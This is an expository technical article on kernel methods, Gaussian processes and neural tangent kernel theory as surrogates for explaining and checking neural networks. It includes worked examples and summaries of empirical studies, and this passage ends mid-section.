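# Kernel and Gaussian process surrogates for explaining and checking neural networks

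## Kernels, Gaussian processes and surrogate models

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the parameters can compute the network's output for any input, but a person cannot tell by reading them why the network produced a particular output or whether that output is likely to be wrong. Kernel machines and Gaussian processes are mathematically simpler models that predict by comparing a new input with each training example and adding up the results. Their predictions follow from a short formula whose parts a person can inspect. Researchers therefore build such models to imitate neural networks, and study the imitation, called a surrogate model, in place of the network.

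A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. The numbers a layer produces for a given input, called its activations, are the network's internal representation of that input. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that measure how fast some quantity changes as each parameter changes. Training uses the gradient of the error to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient of the output at a particular input can also serve as a description of that input.

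### Similarity as an inner product

A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are and that equals an inner product of feature vectors,

$$k(x, x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x'),$$

where $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, possibly an infinite one. For single numbers $x$ and $x'$, one example is $(1 + xx')^2$. Multiplying it out gives $1 + 2xx' + x^2x'^2$, which is the inner product of $(1, \sqrt{2}x, x^2)$ with $(1, \sqrt{2}x', x'^2)$. A model that uses this kernel can fit parabolas without anyone writing the squared feature down.

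With three features the saving is trivial. It matters for a kernel like the squared exponential,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{|x - x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which corresponds to infinitely many features and still takes one line to evaluate, as Rasmussen and Williams (2006) explain in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting $\ell$ is the lengthscale: roughly, how far an input must move before the function value changes much. Networks can supply feature vectors too. Taking $\phi(x)$ to be the gradient of a network's output at $x$ gives the neural tangent kernel, on which much of the later theory rests.

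For $N$ training inputs, the Gram matrix $K$ is the $N \times N$ table of pairwise similarities, $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$. Every entry is an inner product, so for any list of numbers $c$, $c^\top K c$ equals the squared length of $\sum_i c_i\phi(x_i)$ and is never negative. Every kernel must have this property, which an arbitrary similarity score may lack. It guarantees that adding a positive number to each diagonal entry of $K$ makes the matrix invertible, which the prediction formulas require.

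### Two routes to the same prediction

Kernel ridge regression treats prediction as a compromise between fitting the data and staying smooth. Given training inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, it picks the function that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2.$$

The norm $\|f\|$ comes from the kernel and grows as $f$ gets rougher, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily roughness counts. The search runs over a space of functions that may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer is always a finite sum with one term per training point:

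$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + N\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a short argument for this result, the representer theorem. They split any candidate function into a part built from the kernel functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$ at the training points and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part doesn't affect the predictions at the training points, so it increases the norm without improving the fit, and the best function therefore has no orthogonal part.

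A Gaussian process (GP) reaches the same formula through probability. It is a distribution over functions such that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel fix it completely, with the kernel now read as a covariance: similar inputs should have similar function values. Suppose that each target is the function value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Conditioning on the training data then leaves another Gaussian process, the posterior, whose mean and variance at a new input $x_*$ are

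$$\bar f(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\operatorname{var}(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

where $k_*$ lists the similarities between $x_*$ and the training inputs. If $\lambda = \sigma^2/N$, the posterior mean and the kernel ridge prediction are the same function, an equivalence that Kanagawa and colleagues trace back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. The practical difference is the variance, which the GP supplies as a matter of course.

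### A worked example

This example predicts a function's value at $x_* = 0.5$ from two training points, with target 1 at $x = 0$ and target −1 at $x = 2$. It uses the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, $k(x, x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, and noise variance 0.1.

The two training inputs have similarity $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and each has similarity 1 with itself. Adding the noise variance to the diagonal gives

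$$K + 0.1I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving $(K + 0.1I)\alpha = (1, -1)$ gives weights of about 1.037 and −1.037. The test point has similarity $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.882$ to the training point at 0 and $e^{-1.125} \approx 0.325$ to the one at 2. Multiplying each weight by the matching similarity gives contributions of 0.915 and −0.337, which sum to the prediction, 0.578.

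People call kernel machines transparent in the sense that each prediction is exactly the sum of contributions from individual training points. Here, the nearby point raises the prediction towards 1, and the distant one lowers it by about a third as much.

The split is exact, but there are other reasonable ways to credit the training points. The prediction is also linear in the targets, so one could regroup the same sum by target to find how much each $y_i$ contributes. One could also delete a training point, refit, and measure how much the prediction changes.

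| Training point | Contribution (weight × similarity) | Share supplied by its target | Prediction with the point minus prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$, $y = 1$ | 0.915 | 0.778 | 0.873 |
| $x = 2$, $y = -1$ | −0.337 | −0.199 | −0.224 |
| Sum | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.649 |

The deletion effects do not add up to the prediction, because the weight on each point depends on which other points are present. The three columns agree here on which point matters more, but redundant data can make them differ much more. If the training set held a second copy of the point at $x = 0$, each copy would contribute 0.480 to a prediction of 0.621, yet deleting one would lower the prediction by only 0.042, because the other copy's weight would increase to make up most of the loss. A contribution therefore shows how the fitted formula produces its prediction, but not how the prediction would change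 with different data, even for a model this simple.

The variance at $x_* = 0.5$ is 0.249. Without any data it would be 1, so the two observations have reduced it by about three quarters. The standard deviation is about 0.5, and a band of two standard deviations runs from −0.42 to 1.58, so the sign of the function is still uncertain. At $x_* = 10$ both similarities are nearly zero, and the model returns to its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

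The variance formula does not include the targets, so the variance at 0.5 would still be 0.249 if the two observations had been 100 and −100. Rasmussen and Williams point out that this is a general property of the Gaussian distribution. It limits how well a GP can warn of errors. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance measures how far an input lies from the training inputs, with distance defined by the kernel. A region where the model has plenty of data therefore gets a low variance even if the model is badly wrong there. Surprising targets can raise the variance only indirectly, by changing the kernel or noise settings when these are fitted to the data.

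### Learning the kernel's settings

The example simply assumed a lengthscale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. In practice these settings usually come from the data, through the marginal likelihood: the probability density that the model assigns to the observed targets after averaging over every function it allows. For a GP with Gaussian noise it has a closed form,

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}y^\top(K + \sigma^2I)^{-1}y - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K + \sigma^2I| - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

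Fitting the kernel means choosing the settings that maximise the log marginal likelihood, normally by gradient ascent. The first term rewards settings under which the targets are unsurprising. The log-determinant term penalises flexible settings, which spread their probability over many possible datasets and so assign less to any one of them.

In the two-point example the total is −2.96. Raising the lengthscale to 3 makes the model less flexible, and the determinant term improves from −0.09 to +0.28. But the model now gives the values at inputs 2 apart a correlation of 0.80, while the targets are 1 and −1. The fit term drops from −1.04 to −3.34 and the total to −4.90, so the shorter lengthscale has the higher total.

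Rasmussen and Williams run a fuller version of this comparison on data drawn from a GP with lengthscale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When they fix the lengthscale at 0.3 and refit the other settings, the estimated noise falls to 0.00005 and the model treats nearly all the variation as signal. When they fix it at 3, the noise estimate rises to 0.89 and the model attributes most of the variation to noise. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher at the true values than at either alternative. A GP with a very short lengthscale can fit almost any data nearly exactly, but Rasmussen (2022), in the lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, stresses that the marginal likelihood is not higher just because the fit is close.

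Williams (2006) shows in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data, so the result may depend on where the search starts. The marginal likelihood also measures how probable the data are if the model's assumptions hold. When those assumptions fail, Williams recommends cross-validation, which scores predictions of held-out points, as more robust. This matters for surrogates because a trained neural network is not a random draw from any convenient Gaussian process.

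A kernel's fitted settings can also be informative. A common variant gives each input coordinate its own lengthscale, and a very long lengthscale means that the coordinate hardly affects the output. However, a standard kernel uses features fixed in advance instead of learning them as a neural network does. Williams cites David MacKay's question of whether the move from networks to kernel machines discarded something valuable, the ability to learn hidden representations. Williams's partial answer is a kernel that can stretch along learned directions in the input space, not only along the original coordinates.

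### Why exact computation costs N³

Both the mean and the variance require solving a linear system in the matrix $K + \sigma^2I$. The standard method, Cholesky factorisation, works through the $N$ columns one at a time, updating the rest of the $N \times N$ matrix at each step. Rasmussen and Williams put the total at about $N^3/6$ operations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. The variance of each new prediction then takes about $N^2/2$ more operations. Learning the settings requires repeating the factorisation, since every trial lengthscale produces a new matrix.

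Memory often becomes the limit before computing time does. A Gram matrix for 50,000 training images has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at double precision. For a million images, it takes up 8 terabytes. When Rasmussen and Williams modelled the movements of a robot arm from 44,484 examples, they fell back on an approximation built around 4,096 of them. The approximation still did well, with an error of 0.011, compared with 0.075 for linear regression and about 1 for always guessing the average.

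Exact GPs were long considered practical only up to about 10,000 points. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (2025) reviews how iterative solvers on graphics processors raised that limit to around 100,000 in 2018 and a million in 2019, though drawing sample functions from the posterior still took cubic time. *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) passed 10 million points by using kernels that are exactly zero for many pairs of inputs, so most of the Gram matrix does not have to be stored or used in calculations. This helps when the kernel can be chosen freely, but when a surrogate's kernel is made of inner products of a network's gradients, the network determines the kernel's values, and they are rarely exactly zero.

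### Surrogates, from engineering to neural networks

According to *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of Gramacy's (2020) textbook on surrogates, the term "surrogate" came from physics, applied mathematics and engineering. As simulations needed more computing, practitioners ran them a limited number of times, fitted a flexible statistical model, called a surrogate or emulator, to the results, and used it in place of further runs. They usually chose GP regression, borrowed from kriging, which geostatisticians had developed in the 1960s to estimate values between measured sites.

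Many simulation codes are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) proposed treating the unknown output of such a code as one draw from a random process, because this gives a predictor that takes little compute and an estimate of its uncertainty. The randomness represents the modeller's ignorance of the output at inputs nobody has run.

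A trained network fits this template in most respects, since it too is usually a deterministic function that is easy to query but hard to interpret. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) explicitly applies the engineering idea to networks. But while a simulation may take hours per run, a trained network usually answers quickly, so saving time on individual queries is seldom a good reason to replace it. Training takes much longer, and a surrogate that predicts how a network would behave if trained on other data, or with another design, can save a lot of time and computation.

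Kernel surrogates are used to approximate, explain and check neural networks, and each use needs its own test. A surrogate that approximates a network must reproduce its outputs. For a classifier these are usually the logits, which are real numbers and so suit the Gaussian formulas better than class labels do. A surrogate that explains a network must identify the training examples, input features or internal representations behind an output. One that checks a network must flag outputs that are likely to be wrong. It does not need to imitate the network to do this, so a GP fitted to the network's past errors can be useful even though it could never replace the network.

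Engineers mostly wanted surrogates for approximation, and these are not necessarily easy to understand. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish engineering emulators from the simplified, readable proxies that researchers in explainable machine learning also call surrogates. They argue that an emulator can make a simulation harder to understand because it adds another layer of assumptions between the inputs and the physics. A kernel machine with 50,000 training points raises the same concern. Its prediction is an exact sum, but one with 50,000 terms, and if the similarity scores come from a network's gradients, the reason two inputs count as similar may be as obscure as the network itself.

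Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the network's output. High fidelity does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because two models can agree on every input in the set but compute their outputs differently.

The "stated set of inputs" matters because, as Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, an emulator can be accurate on average and still fail in the small region on which the scientific conclusion depends. For a network, that region might be the rare inputs that somebody wanted to check. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, note that equally accurate surrogates can rely on completely different internal logic, so engineers who choose by accuracy alone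 may base a decision on an artefact of the surrogate. They propose comparing the explanations that different surrogates give and looking for disagreement. This catches some artefacts, but surrogates that share a mistaken assumption could agree and all be wrong about the system.

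## Infinitely wide networks as exact kernel models

A neural network is itself a kernel model in two limiting cases, so it needs no fitted surrogate there. Before training, a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider. After training by gradient descent, a sufficiently wide network predicts by kernel regression, with a kernel that its architecture fixes in advance. Both results are theorems about infinite width, so their value for explaining real networks depends on how closely networks of ordinary size follow them.

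### Random networks become Gaussian processes

Consider a network with $d$ input coordinates, one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a single output,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, s\!\left(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $s$ is the nonlinear function. Each weight starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. (Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum, which changes the formulas only slightly.)

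For a fixed input, the output is a sum of $m$ independent random terms with the same distribution, divided by $\sqrt m$. Each term has mean zero because $a_i$ does, so by the central limit theorem the output approaches a Gaussian as $m$ grows. For several inputs, the list of outputs is likewise a scaled sum of independent random vectors, so it approaches a joint Gaussian, as the definition of a Gaussian process requires. Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, established this limit for networks with one hidden layer and noted that output weights from certain heavy-tailed distributions lead to quite different limits.

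The process has mean zero, and its kernel is the covariance of the outputs at two inputs. Terms that pair different neurons average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[s\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)s\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\right)\right].$$

In this formula, two inputs are similar if random neurons tend to respond to them in the same way. Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that the covariance formula is exact at every width. Width only affects how close the distribution is to Gaussian, and the leading deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

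Neal's argument showed that the limit exists but did not give a usable formula for the kernel. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, analytically derived the expectation that defines the kernel for certain nonlinearities and weight distributions. This made it possible to predict with infinitely many hidden neurons in the cubic time a GP usually takes.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by induction. They let the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, so that each layer receives inputs that already follow a Gaussian process. The kernel then builds up one layer at a time:

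$$\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x') = \frac{x\cdot x'}{d}, \qquad \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[s(u)\,s(v)\big].$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x',x')$, and covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')$. Each step needs only those three numbers, however large the inputs are. The expectation has a closed form for the ReLU nonlinearity, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that, under broad conditions, deep networks converge to Gaussian processes as their width increases.

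Conditioning this GP on data gives the predictions of an infinitely wide network under Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Lee and colleagues compared the GP with networks trained by gradient descent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), treating the class labels as numbers to predict. The networks' accuracy approached the GP's as they became wider. The GP's variance also correlated strongly with the trained networks' errors. The theory of random networks doesn't explain why gradient descent should give results similar to the GP's.

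### Training as kernel regression

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, supplied a theory of training. Write $\theta$ for the list of all the parameters and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. If the parameters move only a little, a first-order expansion approximates the network well:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

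This model can still be a complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the parameters. Its features are the gradients of the network's output, and the corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The same kernel emerges from the training equations without any approximation. Suppose that training minimises half the sum of squared errors on $N$ examples by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, called gradient flow. The parameters then move according to

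$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$, so

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training error therefore changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the similarity between $x$ and that training example. The equation holds for a network of any width, but the gradients depend on the parameters, so $\Theta$ starts out random and changes during training.

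Jacot and colleagues proved that both problems disappear in the infinite-width limit. The one-hidden-layer network shows why. Writing $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the sums that enter neuron $i$ at inputs $x$ and $x'$, and $\dot s$ for the slope of $s$, its kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[s(u_i)s(v_i) + a_i^2\,\dot s(u_i)\dot s(v_i)\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\right].$$

At the start of training, the kernel is an average over $m$ independent neurons, so as $m$ grows it approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the random draw, by the law of large numbers. It stays near that value during training because each weight needs to move only slightly. The output's slope with respect to each weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so if the weights of all $m$ neurons move by about $1/\sqrt m$ in directions that change the output the same way, their effects add up to a change of order 1. Movements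 this small barely alter any term in the average, so the kernel barely changes, a regime called lazy training.

In a deep network the limiting kernel follows a recursion alongside the one for $\Sigma$, starting from $\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}$:

$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x')\,\mathbb{E}\big[\dot s(u)\,\dot s(v)\big] + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x').$$

The last term comes from training the output layer and the first from training the layers below it. The two kernels can rank similarity quite differently. For two inputs of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, the recursions for a ReLU network without biases give the following values, as a fraction of each input's similarity to itself:

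| Hidden layers | GP kernel of the untrained network | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.450 |

With the kernel constant, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let $K$ be the $N\times N$ Gram matrix of NTK values between training inputs, $k_x$ the list of NTK values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $f_0$ the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs. The vector of training errors $r$ obeys $dr/dt = -Kr$, so $r(t) = e^{-Kt}r(0)$. Substituting this into the equation for $f(x)$ and integrating gives

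$$f_t(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + k_x^\top K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-Kt}\big)(y - f_0).$$

Training removes the error along each eigenvector of $K$ at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so it fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason why stopping early can help: the patterns that remain have small eigenvalues and may be mostly noise. As $t$ grows the exponential vanishes, leaving

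$$f_\infty(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + k_x^\top K^{-1}(y - f_0).$$

Averaged over random starting weights, the initial outputs are zero and the trained network's prediction is $k_x^\top K^{-1}y$, which is the GP posterior mean from the previous section with the noise variance set to zero. Each averaged prediction is therefore a sum of contributions from individual training examples.

A trained network's function also depends on its random initial function. The variance across trained networks depends on both kernels, because the initial function has covariance $\Sigma$ and the NTK $\Theta$ determines how training changes it. This variance is therefore not the posterior variance of a GP with kernel $\Theta$, even at infinite width.

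The limiting kernel depends on the nonlinearity, the depth and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the training targets or the final weights. As a surrogate, it would therefore measure similarity between inputs in the same way for every network of the same architecture, whatever task each had learned.

### What the equivalence assumes

The formula for $f_\infty$ requires independent random starting weights, the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, squared loss without a penalty on the weights, infinitely small training steps, and training that continues until the errors vanish. The width must go to infinity while the dataset and the depth stay fixed. With other losses, the kernel still governs training in the limit as long as the total training signal stays bounded, but the solution generally does not have this closed form. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, so the restriction to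 squared loss matters in practice.

The matrix $K$ must also be invertible. Jacot and colleagues prove that $K$ is invertible when the training inputs are distinct and all have length 1, the nonlinearity is not a polynomial, and the network has at least one hidden layer.

Depth makes the width condition harder to meet. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, review bounds in which the required width grows as the sixth power of the depth, or even exponentially. Very deep networks have a separate problem, even at infinite width. As layers are added, the normalised NTK assigns almost the same similarity to every pair of distinct inputs, so the predictor can no longer distinguish between new inputs. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that scaling the depth and stopping time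 appropriately as the dataset grows can avoid this in ReLU networks.

### How wide is wide enough?

A limit theorem alone does not establish what happens at any particular width. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives explicit widths for one case, with a proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked step by step. The network has one hidden layer, uses the smooth S-shaped nonlinearity tanh, and keeps its biases frozen during training. Its neurons start in pairs that share input weights but have output weights of +1 and −1, so the network's initial output is exactly zero.

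The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the expected starting Gram matrix is at least some positive number $\lambda_0$. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability gradient flow has exactly one solution, and the training errors shrink at least as fast as

$$\|r(t)\|^2 \le \|y\|^2 e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}.$$

The main difficulty is a circular dependence. The kernel stays stable if the weights move little, the weights move little if the errors decay quickly, and the errors decay quickly if the kernel stays stable. Zhu resolves this by considering the first moment at which the weights' movement could exceed its bound and showing that no such moment exists.

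Two conditions set the width. The starting kernel must be close to its expected value, and it must not drift far during training. Zhu evaluated both for a 99% guarantee on small synthetic datasets, with $\lambda_0$ estimated numerically:

| Training points | Width sufficient for the starting kernel | Width sufficient to limit drift |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

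The 16-point problem has 8 input coordinates, so a network with even the smallest width in the last column would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ trainable weights. Halverson says the strongest current networks have trillions of parameters, which is thousands of times fewer. The width required by the drift condition grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of training points, so realistic datasets would need far wider networks.

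These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so a much narrower network may behave in the same way. The proof multiplies together worst-case bounds from each step, and looseness in those bounds inflates the final figure. Zhu shows this for the condition on the starting kernel. Replacing a crude measure of variance with a sharper one reduced the estimated width for a fixed level of accuracy by a factor of 36 to 53 for 16 points and 94 to 121 for 32, with no change to the network. The main theorem does not yet use the sharper measure, and using it would not relax the drift condition, which requires a much larger width.

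The theorem also establishes only that the network fits its training data at a predictable rate, which is weaker than full agreement with kernel regression. Zhu has a separate Lean proof that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, but this proof assumes that the errors decay, and Zhu has not yet combined the two results.

### Tests on usable networks

Networks narrower than the sufficient widths may still behave as kernel models, so experiments are needed to check whether they do. Wenger and colleagues tested predictions of the theory in optimisation, decision-making under uncertainty and learning a sequence of tasks.

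The optimisation test concerned natural gradient descent, a method that rescales each step using information about how the parameters affect the outputs. Earlier theory guarantees that it converges quickly if the starting Gram matrix has no zero eigenvalue and the Jacobian, the table of output gradients on the training data, remains stable when the parameters move within a certain distance. Wenger and colleagues summarised the Jacobian's change in a number that must not exceed 1/2 for the guarantee to apply.

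The first test used 16 synthetic training points and a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which the theory covers. The eigenvalue condition held from a width of around 500, but the stability condition failed at every width tested, up to 10⁷. For this network, the Jacobian's change shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$, where $m$ is the width, so reducing it tenfold requires a network a million times wider. Deeper networks also failed the stability condition. A ten-layer WideResNet, a standard image-recognition architecture, missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude on 400 images from CIFAR-10, and more data made the violation worse.

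This is strong evidence that the guarantee doesn't apply to such networks, but weaker evidence that they don't behave like kernel models, because the stability condition is only sufficient. The condition must hold at every parameter setting within the chosen distance, and Wenger and colleagues tested it at random settings on the boundary of that region. Gradient descent may follow a path along which the Jacobian changes less than it does at those settings.

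The second test measured performance on contextual bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. NeuralUCB scores each action by the network's predicted reward plus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty, so it sometimes tries actions about which little is known. NTK theory supplies a formula for the multiple, but the formula soon gave very large values, and the algorithm explored almost all the time. On standard benchmark datasets it often did no better than choosing at random, and increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference.

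The uncertainty estimates, which came from the trained network's gradients, were still useful. The same algorithm achieved the best results when it used a small constant multiple of them, although nobody could know the right constant in advance. Setting the scale by marginal likelihood worked almost as well. The failure therefore came from the theoretical formula for the multiple.

Networks that train on one task after another often become worse at the earlier ones. Kernel theory suggests that wide networks should forget less, because their parameters hardly move. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a network with one hidden layer that learned to classify digits at successive rotations. As the width grew, the network forgot less and the relative change in its weights approached zero. WideResNets trained on image tasks also forgot less as width grew after five passes through each dataset,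 but mainly because the wider networks had learned each task less well to begin with. After fifty passes they learned the tasks properly, and greater width no longer reduced forgetting. Their weights still moved substantially at widths beyond those in common use.

A more direct comparison is to train a wide network and compute the matching kernel regression on the same data. Liu, Tai and colleagues did this with hidden layers of 10,000 ReLU neurons (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025). In each of 50 trials, they generated 1,000 examples with 15 input coordinates and drew the targets from a GP whose kernel was a one-hidden-layer NTK. They trained on two thirds of the examples and measured the root mean squared error on the rest.

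| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.2072 | 0.1919 |
| NTK, version that generated the data | 0.0629 | 0.0629 |
| NTK, original version of Jacot and colleagues | 0.0630 | 0.0629 |
| NTK, version without biases | 0.0809 | 0.0836 |
| GP kernel of the untrained network | 0.0634 | 0.0635 |

Adding a layer reduced the network's error by about 7%, but it barely changed the error of the two NTKs with biases and raised that of the NTK without biases by about 3%. If the equivalence were exact, each network and its kernel should have had similar errors, and the extra layer should have affected them similarly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are too strong to hold in practice.

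The gap in error is large, but its cause is less clear. Kernel regression has an advantage here because the data came from an NTK. Its formula also describes training that has run to completion, whereas the networks trained for a fixed number of passes, 3,000 with one hidden layer and 6,000 with two. The longer training may partly explain the deeper network's improvement. A single network also keeps part of its random initial function, which the kernel predictor leaves out.

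Liu and colleagues also regard the good performance of the untrained network's kernel as evidence against equivalence, since an untrained network has learned nothing from the data. This inference is weak because kernel regression learns from the data whichever kernel it uses. Using this kernel corresponds to training only the output layer of an infinitely wide network.

### The NTK as a baseline, and the choice of scaling

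St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the NTK remains a good baseline for the behaviour of large networks, even where it isn't exact. Its closed-form solution can stand in for networks too large to train. They cite earlier comparisons in which NTK regression often outperformed finite networks, although conventional convolutional networks, the usual design for images, generally did better than the NTK. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that researchers have also used the kernel's eigenvalues to predict whether and how fast an architecture will train. These uses require the kernel to be informative about an architecture in general, which is a lower standard than reproducing a particular network's predictions.

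St-Arnaud and colleagues also dispute the claim that nothing inside a lazy network changes. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer's activations moved from their starting values. The Euclidean distance was 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, although no single neuron's activation moved by more than about 0.1 on average. This is compatible with a constant kernel in the limit, because the kernel averages over neurons, and many tiny changes can together have a large effect on the output while barely changing that average. However, the largest single-neuron movement rose from 0.096 to 0.138 between the two widths, so the experiment does not show the individual changes vanishing as the theory predicts.

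Whether a wide network becomes lazy depends on its parametrisation, which is how its outputs and learning rate scale with width. The argument for a constant kernel relied on dividing the output by $\sqrt m$. Huang and Deng describe the main alternative, mean-field scaling, which divides by $m$ and raises the learning rate to compensate. Each neuron then has much less influence on the output, so to change the output by a fixed amount, the neurons must typically move by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network widens. This changes their responses to the inputs, and therefore the kernel.

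An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features under one scaling and keep a constant kernel under another, so Wenger and colleagues limit their conclusions to current architectures under the scalings they tested. They leave open whether theories based on other scalings describe wide networks better. A surrogate for a feature-learning network needs a kernel that reflects how training changed the network, which cannot be determined from the architecture alone.

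## How training changes a network's kernel

The empirical NTK $\Theta_t$, the NTK of an actual finite network at training time $t$, changes as training updates the parameters. In lazy training it stays close to its starting value $\Theta_0$, so one kernel describes the whole run. In feature learning, training changes the network's internal representation, and the kernel changes with it.

### A model small enough to solve

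A model with two layers and no nonlinearity, $f(x) = a\,(w\cdot x)$, shows both behaviours. Its gradient is $w\cdot x$ with respect to the number $a$ and $ax$ with respect to the vector $w$, so its kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x') + a^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

Suppose that the target is simply the first input coordinate, $x_1$, that the training inputs cover every direction, and that training starts from $w = 0$ and $a = A$. The starting kernel is $A^2\,x\cdot x'$, which weights all coordinates equally. Training ends when $aw = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The vector $w$ then points along the first coordinate, and the kernel has become

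$$\lVert w\rVert^2x_1x_1' + a^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

This kernel gives extra weight to the one coordinate that matters. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$ fixed at $A^2$, which together with $a\lVert w\rVert = 1$ determines the size of that extra weight.

| Starting value $A$ | Final $a^2$ | Final $\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Weight of the first coordinate relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.01 | 0.01 | 1.0001 |
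| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 1.99 |

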